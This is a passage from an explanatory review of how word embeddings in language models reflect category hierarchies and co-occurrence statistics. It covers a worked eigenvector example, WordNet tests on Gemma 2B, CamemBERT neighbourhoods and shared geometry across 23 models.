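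Words close together in WordNet's tree of categories occur near each other in text more often than words far apart in it. Word2vec's geometry follows largely from a table of how much more often each pair of words occurs together than chance would predict. Suppose the table covers "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", with 1 for a word paired with itself, 0.4 for two different plants or two different animals, and 0.1 for a plant with an animal. The main directions are the table's eigenvectors, which are patterns of values across the words that multiplication by the table rescales without changing their shape. The scaling factor measures a pattern's strength.

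| Pattern over flower, tree, bird, fish | Strength |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.6 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1.2 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0.6 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0.6 |

The first pattern is the same for all four words. Of the remaining patterns, the strongest separates plants from animals, and weaker ones make finer divisions. Nava and Wyart prove that broad divisions come before finer ones in any complete binary tree, provided co-occurrence falls steadily with distance and stays above chance.

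Nava and Wyart tested their theory on 15-word trees from WordNet. Both the co-occurrence vectors and the vectors Gemma 2B uses to score possible next words matched the predicted directions far better than shuffled words did. The theory also reproduced the angles of nearly 90 degrees that Park and others had reported, so those angles are not evidence of a special mechanism for categories. However, Nava and Wyart excluded ambiguous words and did not study how context changes a vector.

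In contextual embeddings, the match with word co-occurrence counts may be much more local. In *Geometry of Semantic Space*, Bounias and Ploux (2026) compared the French encoder CamemBERT with a network of words that occur together in a public consultation. The two agreed on each word's closest neighbours, but the agreement mostly disappeared beyond the first ten to fifteen. The study covers one collection of texts, and CamemBERT's cosine similarities clustered around 0.9. Bounias and Ploux did not correct for this anisotropy, which may have hidden some of the wider structure.

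### What different models share

Schiekiera and colleagues found that eight decoders arrange common nouns in similar ways. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) extended the comparison to 23 models from six families. The researchers put about 300 words into the same prompts and compared the models' patterns of similarity between words. At matching depths, most pairs of models scored above 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement.

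The models resembled one another more closely than they resembled word2vec or GloVe, so simple co-occurrence counts don't explain everything the models share. This is compatible with Nava and Wyart's result, which concerns vectors without context. Longer patterns in the training text could still explain the rest.

Hu and colleagues also measured how a prompt moves a word, for example by asking what feelings the word evokes. Their figures imply that a typical word moved at an angle of about 38 to 50 degrees to the average direction, whereas unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart. Much of the movement is therefore common to all words, as Gupta and colleagues found for the days of the week. Hu and colleagues stress that each word also moves in its own way. These differences partly carry over between models, so they are not just noise. By observing which words moved alike in Qwen2.5-7B,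 Hu and colleagues could predict the movements of other words in three different models better than chance.
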